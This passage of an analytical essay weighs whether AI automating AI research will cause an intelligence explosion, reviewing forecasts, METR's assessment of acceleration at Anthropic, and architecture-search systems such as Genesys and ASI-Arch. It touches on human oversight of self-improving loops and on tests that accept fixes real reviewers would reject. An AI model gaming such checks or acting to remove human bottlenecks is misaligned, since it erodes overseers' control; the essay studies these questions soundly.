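Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on LessWrong, is more doubtful about language models than Demski but thinks less is missing than Benson-Tilsen does. In *A Bear Case* (2025), he argues that they can handle problems whose solutions appear in the training data, and can generalise to some problems close to those. He thinks that when a model seems insightful in brainstorming, it is often because the user is choosing which suggestions to follow, and that the model alone would pick the good ones no more often than chance. A search run by such a model would have to rely entirely on outside tests to tell good designs from bad.

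In October 2025 Ruthenis went further and gave rough probabilities for four scenarios:

- Current models are already generally intelligent and will improve steadily to superintelligence (5 percent).
- They are not generally intelligent but will become so, probably in a sudden jump (10 percent).
- They never become generally intelligent but still manage to automate research on language models (5 percent).
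- They never become generally intelligent and can't automate even that research (80 percent).

He warned that the exact numbers meant little. The third scenario is the interesting one here because its loop needs no original thinking. A program can check the results of much language model research, such as whether a benchmark score went up, so a model could keep trying until something worked. Improvement would speed up enormously, then stop at the limit of the current approach. The final system might do in hours what would take a person centuries and still be unable to come up with a new idea. The loop would close, but it would refine the existing kind of AI without discovering the next kind.

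The three doubters disagree about how much is missing, and this affects how well their case holds up against automated search. Byrnes expects one compact core, and therefore a sudden change. Benson-Tilsen expects many ideas, which would probably take longer to find and would make it less likely that any one discovery changes everything. Ruthenis thinks few insights remain and allows that the next approach could be only a slight change to the architecture of language models. Automated search might find such a change by testing thousands of designs close to existing ones, even if he is right to doubt that models have original ideas.

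### How the 2025 predictions have fared

Ruthenis made the most checkable predictions, and his record is mixed. In *A Bear Case* he mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2025. He was roughly right: models scored 94 percent by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He also predicted that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would bring only subtle improvements and "meaningless benchmark jumps". Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the best score on its index of many benchmarks had risen faster than the earlier trend. Benchmark gains alone can't refute someone who considers them meaningless, but new mathematical proofs are harder to dismiss.

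He had predicted that reports of AI making discoveries by itself would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked, and for a while they often did. A comment under *AI #149* notes that a model's supposedly original solution to Erdős problem 897 was already in the literature. It also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on problem 728, which AI solved "more or less autonomously"; no one could find an earlier copy of that result. Other forecasters then underestimated progress too. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Within months its author thought the prediction had clearly failed, though on a closer look the case was more ambiguous.

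The proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed that Ruthenis's prediction about discoveries was wrong, at least in mathematics. He hadn't expected longer chains of reasoning to solve mathematics, and had written that if it were solved, this "might invalidate the rest of my predictions". AI has not solved all of mathematics, but it has come much closer than he expected.

Byrnes had seen many of these results by the summer of 2026, though not the Riemann proof, and they had not changed his mind. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), he compares reinforcement learning's contribution to an elephant and imitation's to Mount Everest. In his example, which uses invented numbers, an untrained network has about a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of completing a task. If imitation raises that chance to 0.1 percent and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90 percent, imitation has supplied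 about 322 of the 332 doublings in probability. He agrees that the last ten doublings determine whether the model is useful, but the example fits his view that models mostly rearrange concepts they got from people. AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human Go theory after days of playing against itself, and he sees nothing on that scale when developers add reinforcement learning to a language model.

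As further evidence, Byrnes says that mathematicians with the right background can quickly understand the new AI results using concepts they already have, whereas other mathematicians often need a long time to absorb a great human advance. But a proof that no person had found can still use only familiar concepts, and so could a better architecture.

He still thinks language models cannot do a certain kind of figuring things out, "not now and not ever", but admits that he finds it hard to turn this into predictions about what they will fail to do in the real world. That makes his view hard to test and therefore easy to keep. His claim about closed systems is easier to test, because it would be false if a group of language models invented useful concepts and trained them into their own weights with no new human ideas coming in.

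## The case that the loop will close but not run away

Someone can reject Byrnes's claim about closed systems and still not expect an explosion. A third group thinks AI will take over most or all of AI development while progress stays fairly steady. They can accept that better architectures will lead to better AI researchers, but they doubt that each discovery will therefore speed up the next.

### Losses in the loop

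The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued for this position in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026). He argues that a runaway loop needs models that keep producing better models, improvements that get larger each time, and no loss of efficiency along the way. He expects models to become central to AI development, but thinks friction will absorb so much of the extra effort that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect.

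Much of the friction arises because little of the research is easy to automate. Agents are already good at improving a single number, such as a small model's error in predicting text, but that doesn't always make the model more useful to people. Lambert reckons that over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, which developers have to gain without damaging the model's other abilities. The best researchers get many ideas to work together, which he considers a very different skill from improving one number. During his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, there was also excitement about AutoML, the automated search for architectures and settings, but it never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, including some of the choosing of architectures, but doubts that they will produce the next paradigm.

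Lambert also argues that adding agents helps less and less, partly because similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and partly because someone has to give the agents work. A researcher who directs three or four agents gains a lot, and some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. He expects models to have the same trouble when they direct agents.

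The last friction he describes is that people decide who gets the computers. Agents now work on small improvements that use less than $1 million of resources a day, and he doubts companies would set aside billions of dollars' worth for agents to develop whole models alone. He thinks this slows progress only slightly, though it matters more for whether the loop ever closes completely.

One objection is that developers can also use automation to reduce these frictions. They can score designs on many measures at once, start agents from different ideas to vary their proposals, and have a model divide up the work. A company whose agents kept beating its researchers would also have a strong reason to give the agents more computers. In the Anthropic safety project that used 800 hours of agent work, the agents ran in parallel and shared their findings. Their task was to get a strong model to perform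 well under a weaker supervisor. Anthropic reports that they closed 97 percent of the gap between the supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, whereas two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. So parallel agents can be very productive on a suitable problem. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, which is the kind of loss Lambert describes.

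### Amdahl's law

Lambert illustrates the limit on parallel agents with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays at its old speed, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI can speed up 90 days of the work. If AI makes that part ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, and if it makes it a hundred times faster, 10.9. The first tenfold improvement saves 81 days and the second only about eight. Even if AI made that part instant, the other ten days would remain, so the project can be at most ten times faster. AI can therefore keep getting better while each improvement saves less time.

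In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, but the extra code made human review a new bottleneck. Employees working with the models also came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

Amdahl's law treats the slow share as fixed, but companies are trying to shrink it. If automation removed half of the ten slow days in the example, the limit on the speedup would rise from tenfold to twentyfold. At Anthropic, Claude now reviews proposed code changes before they are merged. A retrospective test found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had got past Anthropic's existing checks, so the test shows that Claude is a useful addition to them. Whether it could replace human reviewers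 depends on how many of the bugs they catch would get past it.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks people will still keep a share of the work. He was responding in September 2026 to a chart in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that showed the highest level of automation still at 0 percent. He expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving people the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He cites programming as a precedent. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much their users have gained. Narayanan also welcomes the human bottleneck because it keeps people in control. People may therefore choose to keep some of the slow share, at least where competitors don't force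 them to give it up.

Even a fixed limit on the speed of AI development can be very high. If development settled at ten times its old speed, it would no longer be accelerating, but it would still make a decade's worth of progress each year.

### A doubling at Anthropic

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI R&D at Anthropic was accelerating. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

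The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where Lambert would expect AI to help most. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) adds that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public.

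If the estimate is roughly right, progress has departed from its earlier trend. But Lambert had written in March that 2026 would "feel like a huge step", and his view allows for the pace to double once and then hold steady, though not to keep doubling.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it might. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) first estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better methods, so to double total progress, researchers must be finding better methods perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, which implies four to nine times as much effective labour. She raises this to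 about ten because the easy improvements run out faster when research speeds up. She considers the number very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve.

On these figures, making researchers ten times faster made the models improve only twice as fast, a large loss, much as Lambert predicted. Cotra answers that the speed-up of researchers will keep growing as AI improves. If the acceleration compounds, her "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that year. But Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, had estimated in September that the feedback would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

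### Learning at the pace of releases

Even without any human bottlenecks, the loop could be slow because of how language models learn. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of notes on LessWrong, Nesov expects language models to automate the whole process of building their successors. But he thinks that without a breakthrough such as continual learning, models would gain deep new skills only between releases, when developers train the weights.

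Fast thinking does little to fix this, because a difficult invention can require a long series of lessons, each of which makes sense only after the one before. With a new model every three months, an invention that needs ten such lessons would take two and a half years, even if each model reasoned a hundred times faster than a person.

Nesov doesn't expect larger models to make up for it. He estimates that hardware made models with about 2 trillion weights practical in 2025 and 20 trillion in 2026, and that it will allow 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032. These tenfold increases take one year, then two, then four. If each improves ability by a similar amount, as he thinks it might, progress from size alone will slow just as the models take over the work of building their successors.

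All of this assumes that AI keeps learning the way it does now, and a new architecture could change that. A system that updated its own weights as it worked might get through the ten lessons in days. One that needed much less data would probably also train faster, so releases could come sooner even without continual learning. Nesov accepts this, and his baseline forecast is many years of recursive self-improvement without superintelligence, possibly followed by its sudden arrival. A long steady period would therefore be poor evidence that progress will stay steady.

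He doesn't expect the slow loop to find the faster way of learning especially quickly, since inventing it may take many lessons too. But in an older note he argued that AIs that were merely competent engineers could eventually reach the missing abilities by experimenting with designs. The two notes are compatible only if such a search takes a long time. Slow learning is a much smaller obstacle if the model can reach a good design through many trials that each take little compute than if it must first understand something nobody understands yet.

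### Practice that a data centre can't supply

Other sceptics think the loop will run short of data. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published in the newsletter Transformer in July 2026, described a dispute between these sceptics and people who expect automated research to transform the world within a year. Both sides mostly agree that general AI will need new discoveries. The optimists expect these within months once AI does the research, while the sceptics think they could take five years, twenty years or longer.

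Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that AI gets good at what it can practise. Programmers leave their work behind as text, so a model can practise programming. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. Reed compares training on such material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Even a system that needs a thousand times less data would gain nothing in jobs for which there is no data.

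He doesn't think simulations can fill the gap. An AI that doesn't understand a job can't tell whether its simulation of the job is right, and some information, such as what customers will pay for, doesn't exist until real people make choices. Even in programming, the available tests are imperfect. On SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing bugs in real software, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. He thinks AI that improved itself in an isolated data centre would get better and better at tests without getting much better at anything else.

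Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought replies in *Transformer* that people show much less data can be enough. A teenager, for example, learns to drive in about 20 hours. He argues that an AI that had mastered many digital skills would probably have found a general way of learning, and would then need only small samples from the physical world. Reed answers that evolution developed human learning on a huge variety of real problems, and that researchers in a data centre would have no similar set of problems for comparing learning algorithms. This makes it hard to test an algorithm meant to learn anything, but is less of a problem for one that only has to learn AI research.

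In his essay, Reed largely grants that AI can automate AI research but denies that superintelligence in other fields would quickly follow. If he is right, the loop could speed up enormously and still produce systems that are bad at running a company. He went further in Transformer, saying that a lack of data would slow AI research too, because much of what researchers and chip makers know is in their heads. Even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, he suspects that developers would need months of recordings to begin, and that their first attempt to train on them would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training exercises for AI developers, similarly finds that the supply of experts limits how fast he can make good exercises.

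AI companies are in a better position with their own research than with almost any other work, though. They own the code and the results of their experiments, including the failures, and they employ the experts. A search for architectures that run on existing chips would need very little of what TSMC's employees know.

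## Have language models found better architectures?

Programs were finding better architectures before language models could write code. Their results are a baseline for judging how much a language model adds to a successful search.

### Automated search before language models

In conventional neural architecture search, people define a search space, which is a set of operations and rules for connecting them. A program picks a design from this space, trains a small network with it and records the network's score. It uses the scores to choose the next designs, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

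In 2019 David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le at Google searched for a better transformer in a paper called *The Evolved Transformer*. Their program started with the original transformer, made random changes, and kept building on the versions that scored well. It stopped training poor designs early, which left more compute for the promising ones. The best design matched the larger of the original transformers at English-to-German translation with 37.6 percent fewer weights.

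Two years later So and other Google researchers published *Primer*, which searched over individual mathematical operations instead of ready-made layers. Most of the benefit came from two small changes: squaring the output of a standard function called ReLU, and adding a short convolution, which mixes each word's numbers with those of the few words before it. By Google's own measurements, Primer matched an ordinary transformer with about a quarter of the training compute at 500 million weights and a third at 1.9 billion. Nvidia later used the squared ReLU in its Nemotron-4 language models, so at least one component found by automated search has reached large commercial models.

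In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that picking designs from the menu at random worked at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method of the time, on a language test and an image test. Much of the success of architecture search evidently came from the people who wrote the menu, so a comparison with random search matters.

*EvoTreeNAD* (2026) explains that conventional architecture search optimises within a specified space, while a language model can write and modify the network's code. The model can therefore propose an operation that nobody listed in advance, though it may also keep proposing ones it has read about.

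### Genesys

*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, June 2025) describes Genesys, a system that imitates the stages of human research. It starts with five human designs: a transformer and four newer alternatives, Mamba2, RetNet, RWKV6 and TTT. Each new design then goes through the same steps.

1. A program selects an earlier design to change or, less often, two designs to combine. It mostly favours designs that have scored well.
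2. A proposer agent searches a library of 297 papers and the web, then writes a research proposal. A reviewer agent rates it, and only proposals with at least 4 out of 5 go ahead.
3. A planner agent divides the work into units, and a coder agent writes them one at a time. Automatic checks make sure that the code runs, that the network can learn, and that it can't see the words it is supposed to predict.
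4. A program trains a small network with the design and scores it on 29 benchmarks. The scores influence which designs the system builds on next.

The agents ran on models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, and wrote the code one unit at a time. In a test on 100 proposals, Genesys produced valid code for 92 percent, about 86 percentage points more than when a model wrote the whole design at once. If a design has N units and the model gets each one right with probability q, writing everything at once takes $1/q^N$ attempts on average, while keeping each unit once it passes takes only $N/q$. With eight units and a 50 percent chance of getting each one right, that is 16 attempts instead of 256.

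The system generated 1,162 designs and trained 1,062 of them. To save compute, it tested about a thousand designs at 14 million weights, fewer at each larger size, and only five at 350 million. The language model calls cost about $29 per design, or about $33,000 in total, and the training ran on eight machines with eight graphics chips each.

The search did learn from its results. Over the first 500 designs, the population's average score rose by 5.9 percent when the system chose parents by their scores, and by 1.7 percent when it chose them at random. Both versions used a language model to write the designs, so the difference reflects the value of experimental feedback rather than of the model. The reviewer agents contributed much less, since their ratings were almost uncorrelated with how well a design later performed.

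The final gain was tiny. At 350 million weights, the best new design, a transformer variant called Geogate, averaged 61.81 percent on nine tests, against 61.78 for the ordinary transformer. At 125 million, the best new design led the best human one by 0.02 points. One of the nine tests has only 71 questions, so a single answer there moves the average by 0.16 points, about five times Geogate's lead. Cheng and colleagues emphasise that their designs won six of the nine tests at the larger size, but it took all five new designs to win those six. Four of the five had lower averages than the transformer, Mamba2 and RWKV7. Genesys therefore shows that the language models of 2024 could design working architectures about as good as the human ones they started from, at least in small networks, but not that they found a better one.

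### ASI-Arch

A month later, a group based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University announced a much bolder result in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. Its system, ASI-Arch, searched for better forms of linear attention, a substitute for the transformer's attention that needs less computation. A transformer compares each word with every earlier one. Linear attention instead updates a fixed-size memory at each word, so doubling the length of a text only doubles the work, but the memory can lose details that a transformer could still look up.

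The starting point was DeltaNet, a human design that updates its memory by the rule

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}.$$

Here S is the memory, a square table of numbers, and k and v are the key and value of the current word. The network looks up the value that the memory already holds for k, subtracts it from v, and writes the difference back, scaled by β. This brings back the running summary of older recurrent networks, but in a form that chips can calculate in parallel during training.

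Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain how the search works in the revised version of their paper, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. A "Researcher" agent receives one of the ten best designs so far, four others from the top fifty, and relevant notes from a digest of about 100 papers. It writes both the idea and the code, because a separate programmer might stray from the idea. Other checks reject near-copies and faulty code. An "Engineer" agent then trains a network of 20 million weights and fixes errors. A monitor stops any run that is more than twice as slow as DeltaNet or has suspiciously good results. Such results usually mean that the network can see the answers. An "Analyzer" agent then compares the design with related ones and records what seems to have helped. In the main search, the agents ran on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1.

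The system ranks each design by

$$\text{fitness}=\tfrac13\left[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}})+\sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}})+J\right].$$

The first two terms measure improvement over DeltaNet in predicting text and in answering test questions. The function σ keeps a very large improvement in either from dominating. J is a language model's rating of the design's novelty, efficiency and elegance. People chose DeltaNet as the baseline, wrote this formula and supplied the papers, but they didn't propose designs during the run.

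ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet and passed the first filters. The team retested about 150 at 340 million weights and counted 105 as state of the art. It then trained five at 1.3 billion weights on 15 billion tokens (words or word fragments). The project took about 20,000 hours of chip time, which would cost $40,000 at an illustrative $2 an hour. The best design, FusionGatedFIRNet, averaged 52.01 percent on 14 tests, against 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. Its main change was to give short-range and long-range memory separate gates, so that the network can use both fully instead of trading one off against the other.

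### What 105 discoveries are worth

The 2025 paper claimed the first "scaling law for scientific discovery" because the number of state-of-the-art designs grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments. But this counts discoveries without measuring how good they are. If each experiment has the same chance of beating a fixed baseline, which was about 6 percent in this case, the number of winners will grow roughly in proportion to the number of experiments even if the hundredth winner is no better than the first. A scaling law for progress would have to show how the quality of the best design rises with compute.

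Xu and colleagues kept the curve in the revised version and still conclude that breakthroughs "grow steadily with compute". They also offer better evidence. The average loss and benchmark scores of the 50 best designs kept improving after 900 experiments, when the fitness score had begun to level off. This partly answers the objection, but only for networks of 20 million weights.

The baseline was also rather easy to beat, since about three-quarters of the designs did so at the smallest size. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which describes the broader system from the same university, simply reports that 105 designs surpassed DeltaNet. It covers the same 1,773 rounds, so it shouldn't count as a second success.

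A gain of 0.97 points is also hard to distinguish from noise. Gated DeltaNet, a human improvement on DeltaNet, beat it by 0.94 points at 340 million weights but scored 0.58 points lower than it at 1.3 billion, on a larger set of tests. If the gap between two well-known designs can reverse like this, a one-point lead from a single training run is weak evidence. ASI-Arch's five finalists gained an average of 0.77 points on the kinds of test the search used, but only 0.29 on six new ones. Xu and colleagues take the second figure as proof that the designs didn't merely fit the original tests. It does suggest that some of the gain is real, but more than half of it may not carry over to new tests.

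The new designs also trained 18 to 32 percent more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42 to 99 percent more memory. Every design in the final comparison was trained on the same amount of text, not with the same amount of compute. DeltaNet could have processed 48 percent more text in the time the slowest finalist took to train. The final comparison also included no transformer, so it couldn't show that ASI-Arch had found anything better than the architecture that leading models use.

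In the group's favour, the design rules ASI-Arch learned also raised the average scores of three other families of linear-time networks, by 0.14, 0.35 and 2.05 points. The group also compared ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose program for evolving code, using the same language model and 120 attempts each. ASI-Arch produced usable designs in 37.4 percent of attempts, compared with 8.3 percent for OpenEvolve, and cut DeltaNet's training loss by 6.4 percent, compared with 0.9 percent. So its specialised harness helps a great deal. But both systems used a language model, so the comparison doesn't show how well random changes would have done.

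The ideas were mostly familiar. A language model classified the source of each component in the 105 designs and attributed 48.6 percent to human papers, 44.8 percent to the system's earlier experiments and 6.6 percent to original thinking. The best designs usually combined gates and convolutions that people had already tested, and were less likely than the others to use exotic ideas such as mechanisms borrowed from physics. This fits the view that language models can make a lot of progress by recombining what people know.

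### Faster code and better training recipes

Some of the most widely cited results in automated AI research did not change the model's architecture. AlphaEvolve's speed-up of Gemini, for example, came from faster low-level code for the same calculation. "Architecture" can also refer to the design of computer chips rather than neural networks. *ArchAgent* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve discovering new "computer architectures", which here are rules for deciding what data a chip should keep in its cache. The program writes a rule, a simulator measures how many instructions the chip completes per cycle, and the better rules become the basis for the next generation.

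The start-up Recursive had a broader result. Its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (June 2026) reports records on three benchmarks from a system that proposes ideas, implements them, runs experiments and uses the results to choose what to try next. According to Amazon's *Recursive signs 410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI*, one of these records beat a human leaderboard record that had taken two years to build up.

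One of the three benchmarks tests low-level chip code, which doesn't involve changing an architecture. The other two test how well or how quickly a program can train a small language model. In those, contestants may change the architecture, the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), the settings and the code, so you can't tell from a record time or a low loss which of these made the difference. Recursive's scores are therefore good evidence that AI can improve small training programs, but they don't establish that it found a better architecture.

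Many groups now run experiments of this kind on autoresearch, a public project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) explains that an agent edits a single file, trains a small language model for five minutes and checks how well the model predicts new text. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) reports that its agent beat human experts on a similar benchmark. It also says that the agent provably converges to the best result in the "reachable configuration space", but the proof doesn't cover designs that the agent would never propose.

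*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) extended Karpathy's test to nine targets, such as using fewer weights, less memory or less training text without much loss of quality. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra could run 100 experiments per target, each with ten minutes of training. Some of their discoveries changed the architecture. When the target was a smaller model, agents arrived at looped transformers, which send the text through the same layer several times instead of giving each layer its own weights. Researchers were already working on that idea and had published work very similar to a refinement the agents made.

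This test also included a conventional search program, which could only adjust settings that people had listed in advance. It came last, cutting the number of weights from 50.3 million to 26.4 million, while the best agent reached 13.2 million. This comparison is better evidence for language models than anything in Genesys or ASI-Arch, because it shows what the models gain by writing new code. The program isn't quite the random search that Li and Talwalkar's finding calls for, since the agents had much more freedom than it did. Elaborate harnesses didn't always help. A simple one that tested one change at a time came second overall with both models.

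Chen and colleagues then ran a new search that combined and modified these discoveries to find the best model. After an hour of training, the resulting program reached a loss of 2.544, against 2.617 for the original with the same compute. But the program also used discoveries about optimisation and memory, so the result doesn't measure the effect of architecture alone.

Sakana AI similarly distinguishes between changing training methods and changing architectures in its plans. One of its systems found a new training formula that improves mixture-of-experts models. The company plans a later phase in which agents rewrite the architectures of their own underlying models.

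### The searches of 2026

Researchers at Meta have tested AI-found designs against a transformer. In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) presented two systems: AIRA-Compose, which arranges known building blocks, and AIRA-Design, which writes new attention mechanisms and training code. In AIRA-Compose, 11 agents had 24 hours to test designs with millions of weights. The researchers then enlarged the best ones to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights. This produced 14 architectures, some of them transformers and others that mix transformer and Mamba layers. The paper reports that at 1 billion weights, these architectures consistently outperformed that of Llama 3.2, Meta's own transformer.

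Here too it is unclear how much the agents contributed. Scripps AI Enablement's *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)* notes that people defined the design space, the building blocks and the tests. Meta also had an earlier search framework for the same kind of mixed design. *Composer* (Acun and colleagues, 2026) reports that this framework's designs improved accuracy by up to about 2 percent on average over Llama 3.2 and other baselines. The agents' designs beat Composer's as well, so the agents added something, but much of the advantage over Llama may come from the options people chose for them.

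Researchers disagree about which part of the search a language model should do. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), the model takes over a job people used to do, designing a starting architecture and a set of possible variations on it, which a conventional algorithm then searches. In *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026), Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues nearly reverse these roles. Their algorithm chooses the general direction, to keep the search varied, and the model fills in the details and makes the code work. They argue that language models struggle to write complex, valid architectures and keep proposing a narrow set of patterns from their training data.

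In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (October 2026), Liu, An and colleagues tried to solve the same problem with agents alone. They set up 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra, each with notes on a different field, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. The agents kept private notes and shared their results. A program gave more turns to agents whose ideas had improved on the best design so far, but still gave the others some. Two reviewer agents checked each proposal, and another agent wrote the code. New designs had to take less than 1.2 times as long to train as the baseline.

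This search was much smaller than ASI-Arch's but more careful. Its baseline was Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent human design that already outperformed earlier ones at retrieving information from a text. In 80 rounds, the team trained 63 candidates with 150 million weights each. Every candidate received the same amount of compute, so designs that needed more compute per word were trained on less text.

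The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second memory to the table of numbers. It is a single list of numbers, c, that contributes the same background information whatever the network is looking up. Together the two memories predict the current word's value as

$$\hat v = Sk + c.$$

When the prediction is wrong, the network first corrects c and then uses S to correct the remaining error. Agents developed this idea over several rounds. One with a background in linear attention added the list, drawing on an earlier paper. Another changed what the list represents, and the adaptive filtering agent changed the size of the corrections. The next version corrected S first, which improved text prediction but made the network worse at retrieving information. An agent that specialised in predictive representations studied that result and reversed the order.

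The search used a failed experiment to choose a better order, though blind variation might have found the same one. Versions of the team without different backgrounds, private notes or selective allocation of turns all found weaker designs. Each version ran only once, so luck could explain some of the difference. The choice of score also mattered. When the search scored designs only on predicting text, as autoresearch does, it found one that did much better on one text-prediction test but worse on the other three measures.

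Liu and colleagues then trained the winner at 1.3 billion weights, again with equal compute. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 15.74, against 16.05 for the best human designs. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The winner also beat the best human design on each of the other measures, by 0.63 percentage points on common-sense questions, 0.43 on finding facts planted in a text and 0.24 on realistic retrieval. The margins are small but consistent, and the comparison avoids two of ASI-Arch's main weaknesses, the old baseline and the unequal compute.

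All three architectures used for comparison were human designs for linear attention. None was an ordinary transformer or one of ASI-Arch's 105 discoveries, which suggests that those discoveries had not become standard baselines.

### Beside the step to the transformer

There is no public evidence that any leading model uses an architecture found by a language model. Leading companies reveal little about their designs, so one of them may already use such an architecture. Among public results, Context-First DeltaNet has the best-supported gain from a change in architecture alone. ASI-Arch's best design lowered perplexity by more, about 5 percent compared with Mamba2, but the two models did not use equal compute.

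A rough conversion puts this gain on the same scale as the transformer's. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss, which is the natural logarithm of its perplexity, falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of about −0.05. By that rule, lowering perplexity from 16.05 to 15.74 is an efficiency gain of

$$\left(\frac{\ln 16.05}{\ln 15.74}\right)^{1/0.05}\approx 1.15,$$

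about the same as having 15 percent more compute. The rule was meant for text like the training data, and Wikipedia is a somewhat different test, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower than 15 percent. The combined program from *Auto-Research Arena* comes to about 1.8 by the same rule, but that includes the improvements to training.

The best architecture that language models are publicly known to have found improves on a human design by perhaps 15 percent. The 2017 transformer was more than seven times as efficient as Google's recurrent translation system, scoring higher with about a seventh of the compute. Primer, which an evolutionary search found without any language model, had a three- to fourfold efficiency gain by its developers' own estimate. The comparison is a little unfair to today's agents, because they start from designs that people have spent years refining,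 whereas the recurrent networks of 2017 had an obvious bottleneck. The agents have also worked with far less compute. The largest training run for Context-First DeltaNet used roughly a thirty-thousandth of the compute that went into GPT-4.

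## Do gains found in small experiments hold in large models?

Context-First DeltaNet's advantage was measured in a network with 1.3 billion weights, and nobody has publicly tested whether it holds at the size of a leading model. Large trials are rare because training compute grows faster than model size. A network with twice as many weights needs about twice as much text, so training it takes about four times the compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that, by this rule, one run with a billion weights takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million. Running many medium-sized trials also takes a lot of compute. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) reports that training 486 million weights on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 hours on an Nvidia B200 chip. At that rate, four thousand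 trials would take a thousand chips about a week.

The case for running many small experiments therefore holds only if designs that do well in small models also do well in large ones. The evidence for this is mixed.

### Improvements that disappeared

For *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt dozens of published changes to the transformer in a single codebase at Google. They trained a model of about 223 million weights with each change, using the same settings, and most changes brought no meaningful improvement. Most of the changes that helped were small, made the network bigger or slower, or came from people who had used that same codebase. To check for mistakes, the group asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code. The six who replied all said it was correct.

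This experiment tested whether an improvement still works in someone else's code, and gave little evidence about the effect of model size. Still, two of the small changes that did well in it are now standard in language models: SwiGLU, which replaces a simple function inside each layer, and RMSNorm, which keeps a network's numbers in a stable range with less computation. Mixture-of-experts designs also did well and are now common. So a test at 223 million weights was a useful filter, at least for modest changes.

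Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 newer modifications, in models with 1.2 billion weights. They trained the ordinary transformer three times to see how much its scores varied by chance, and set a stricter standard to account for the number of comparisons. Without the stricter standard, 19 useless designs would have a 62 percent chance of producing at least one false winner. Only two modifications passed, and one of them, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion weights in all three attempts.

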